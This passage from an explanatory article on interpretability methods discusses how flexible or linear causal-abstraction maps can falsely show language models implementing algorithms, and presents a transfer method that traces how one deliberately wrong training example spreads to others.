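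The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a map, but Sutter and colleagues found maps that worked well even in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a network sees two pairs of items and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or differ in both. On this task, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy using small networks with random weights.

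They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on texts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to name Juana as the recipient. Flexible maps gave 100% accuracy even in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps was closer to the model's own, although sometimes higher.

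The map's accuracy was low when the test texts used names absent from its training data. Testing the map on new kinds of input can therefore make the prediction harder to satisfy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and draw a similar conclusion. They allow that a network can implement an algorithm even if the matching map is very complicated, but they do not think that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs and after further training. For instance, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging sameness in general, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Failure would suggest that the hypothesis was too broad.

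### Linear maps can also mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Parasite Features* that the problem remains even when the researcher is limited to linear maps. They tested a deliberately absurd rule, that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Pythia-1B does not follow this rule, but they found a linear map that made the model appear to follow it.

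The trick requires one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls the verb. An invented example with two coordinates shows how a linear map can connect them. Let g be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and let the network choose a plural verb whenever s is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both. The map rewrites each state as

u = g and v = s − 2g

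For "man", u is −1 and v is 1. Changing u to +1, its value for "woman", and keeping v at 1 gives s = v + 2u = 3. The network now produces a plural verb, although the connection between gender and number comes entirely from the map and not from the network.

The same paper gives a more plausible example from addition. Llama-3.1-8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91, which requires carrying a one to the tens column. If the model stores the carry separately, inserting its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. A rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates could reliably produce such changes, but rotations alone could not.

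The prediction was exact, but it did not show that the model used those two coordinates to carry. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random directions. This test alone is not conclusive, because the drop is slightly larger than for random directions and later layers may have compensated for some of the damage. However, the researchers could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which an ordinary carry never does. They conclude that matching the algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. The model may still represent the carry in a nonlinear form that their map did not find.

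### Tracing how one wrong example spreads

A prediction also limits what a researcher can discover. If the addition network used a method missing from the table of possible outputs, the tests could show that the proposed algorithm was wrong without revealing the right one. MELBO's search for large displacements found a Minecraft vector that nobody had predicted, but it did not guarantee that the vector was a feature.

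In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) briefly train a language model on one deliberately wrong example and measure how the error spreads to other examples. In doing so, they try to avoid both fixed hypotheses and flexible maps. For example, they might train the model to replace "duck" with the made-up word "glam" in "A duck quacks", then test it on "The duck led her ducklings". If the model uses the same representation in both sentences, changing it for one should affect the other. The training should have less effect on a sentence about eating duck if the model represents the food separately from the bird.

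The training usually takes between one and five steps and can alter all the model's weights. The effect on another example is

transfer = log [ (p′(new) / p(new)) × (p(old) / p′(old)) ]

where p and p′ are the probabilities before and after training, "new" is "glam" and "old" is "duck". Suppose that training raises the probability of "glam" from 0.001 to 0.004 and lowers that of "duck" from 0.20 to 0.10. The odds of "glam" against "duck" are then eight times as high, and the transfer is log 8, or about 2.1.

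They first tested two uses of the ending "-er", in words like "teacher" and words like "taller", and then the different senses of 20 nouns. For each, they calculated how well transfer separated pairs in the same class from pairs in different classes. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The cosine columns show the results of comparing the models' internal states directly, using whichever layer gave the best result.

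| Model | "-er", trained | "-er", untrained | "-er", cosine | Senses, trained | Senses, untrained | Senses, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.529 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.514 | 0.868 | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 |
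| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.537 | 0.908 | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.713 |

The untrained models barely separated the classes, whereas flexible maps could match even random networks to an algorithm. Errors still spread in the untrained models. In untrained RoBERTa-large, the average transfer for "-er" was 0.56 within a class and 0.75 between classes, mainly because some words shared a token. After training, it was 1.73 within a class and almost zero between classes.

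Comparing states directly often worked at least as well. The best-layer cosine scores were higher in all five models for "-er" and in two of the five for word senses. However, finding the best layer required knowing the correct classes, and cosine similarity doesn't show whether the model uses the difference.

In the last experiment, Rozner and Shain used sentences such as "I know who the man liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". They trained Pythia-1.4B to continue such a sentence wrongly with "him", then tested other constructions with a missing object. As a control, they tested closely matched sentences without one, such as those beginning "I know that the man liked". Errors spread about equally to both until training step 512, but by step 2,000 they had begun to spread more to sentences with a missing object. The wrong example hardly affected the model's general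 ability to predict text, as its perplexity rose only from 23.58 to 23.60.

This method avoids the problem of flexible maps because it trains no map and gives the model no labels for the classes. It is still partly limited by the researcher's imagination, because the researcher chooses which wrong example to use, which sentences to test and which classes to compare, although transfer can also reveal unexpected similarities. In the last experiment, transfer also depended on whether the missing object was a person or a thing, which was not the question under study.

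An error can also spread for superficial reasons, as the shared tokens in untrained models show, so the controls matter. The method was less effective for words made up of several tokens. Rozner and Shain add that it is better at finding shared representations than mechanisms, since it does not show how the model encodes a distinction or how to control it.

### When to measure displacement without a prediction

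Displacement is useful for screening. A 24-layer model given a 50-token prompt has 1,200 states that a researcher could patch. Patching them one at a time takes 1,200 runs, while measuring the displacement of all of them takes two. The researcher can start by patching the states that moved most, but should also test some that hardly moved, because a small displacement can have a large effect.

It also helps when nobody knows what to look for, as in MELBO's searches.

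A comparison also needs no prediction if it uses the same network, layer, position and measure throughout, and the perturbations differ only in the property of interest. Chan and colleagues compared HotFlip with random tokens at the same positions in this way.

None of these uses establishes what information a displacement carries, whether the network uses that information, or which algorithm the network follows. A displacement can suggest a hypothesis about these things, but the researcher needs new inputs to test it. If the shop sentence suggests a direction for "closed", the researcher could predict that adding this direction to the state for "The library is now open" will make the model continue as though the library were closed. The prediction fails if the model continues as before or starts writing about shops.
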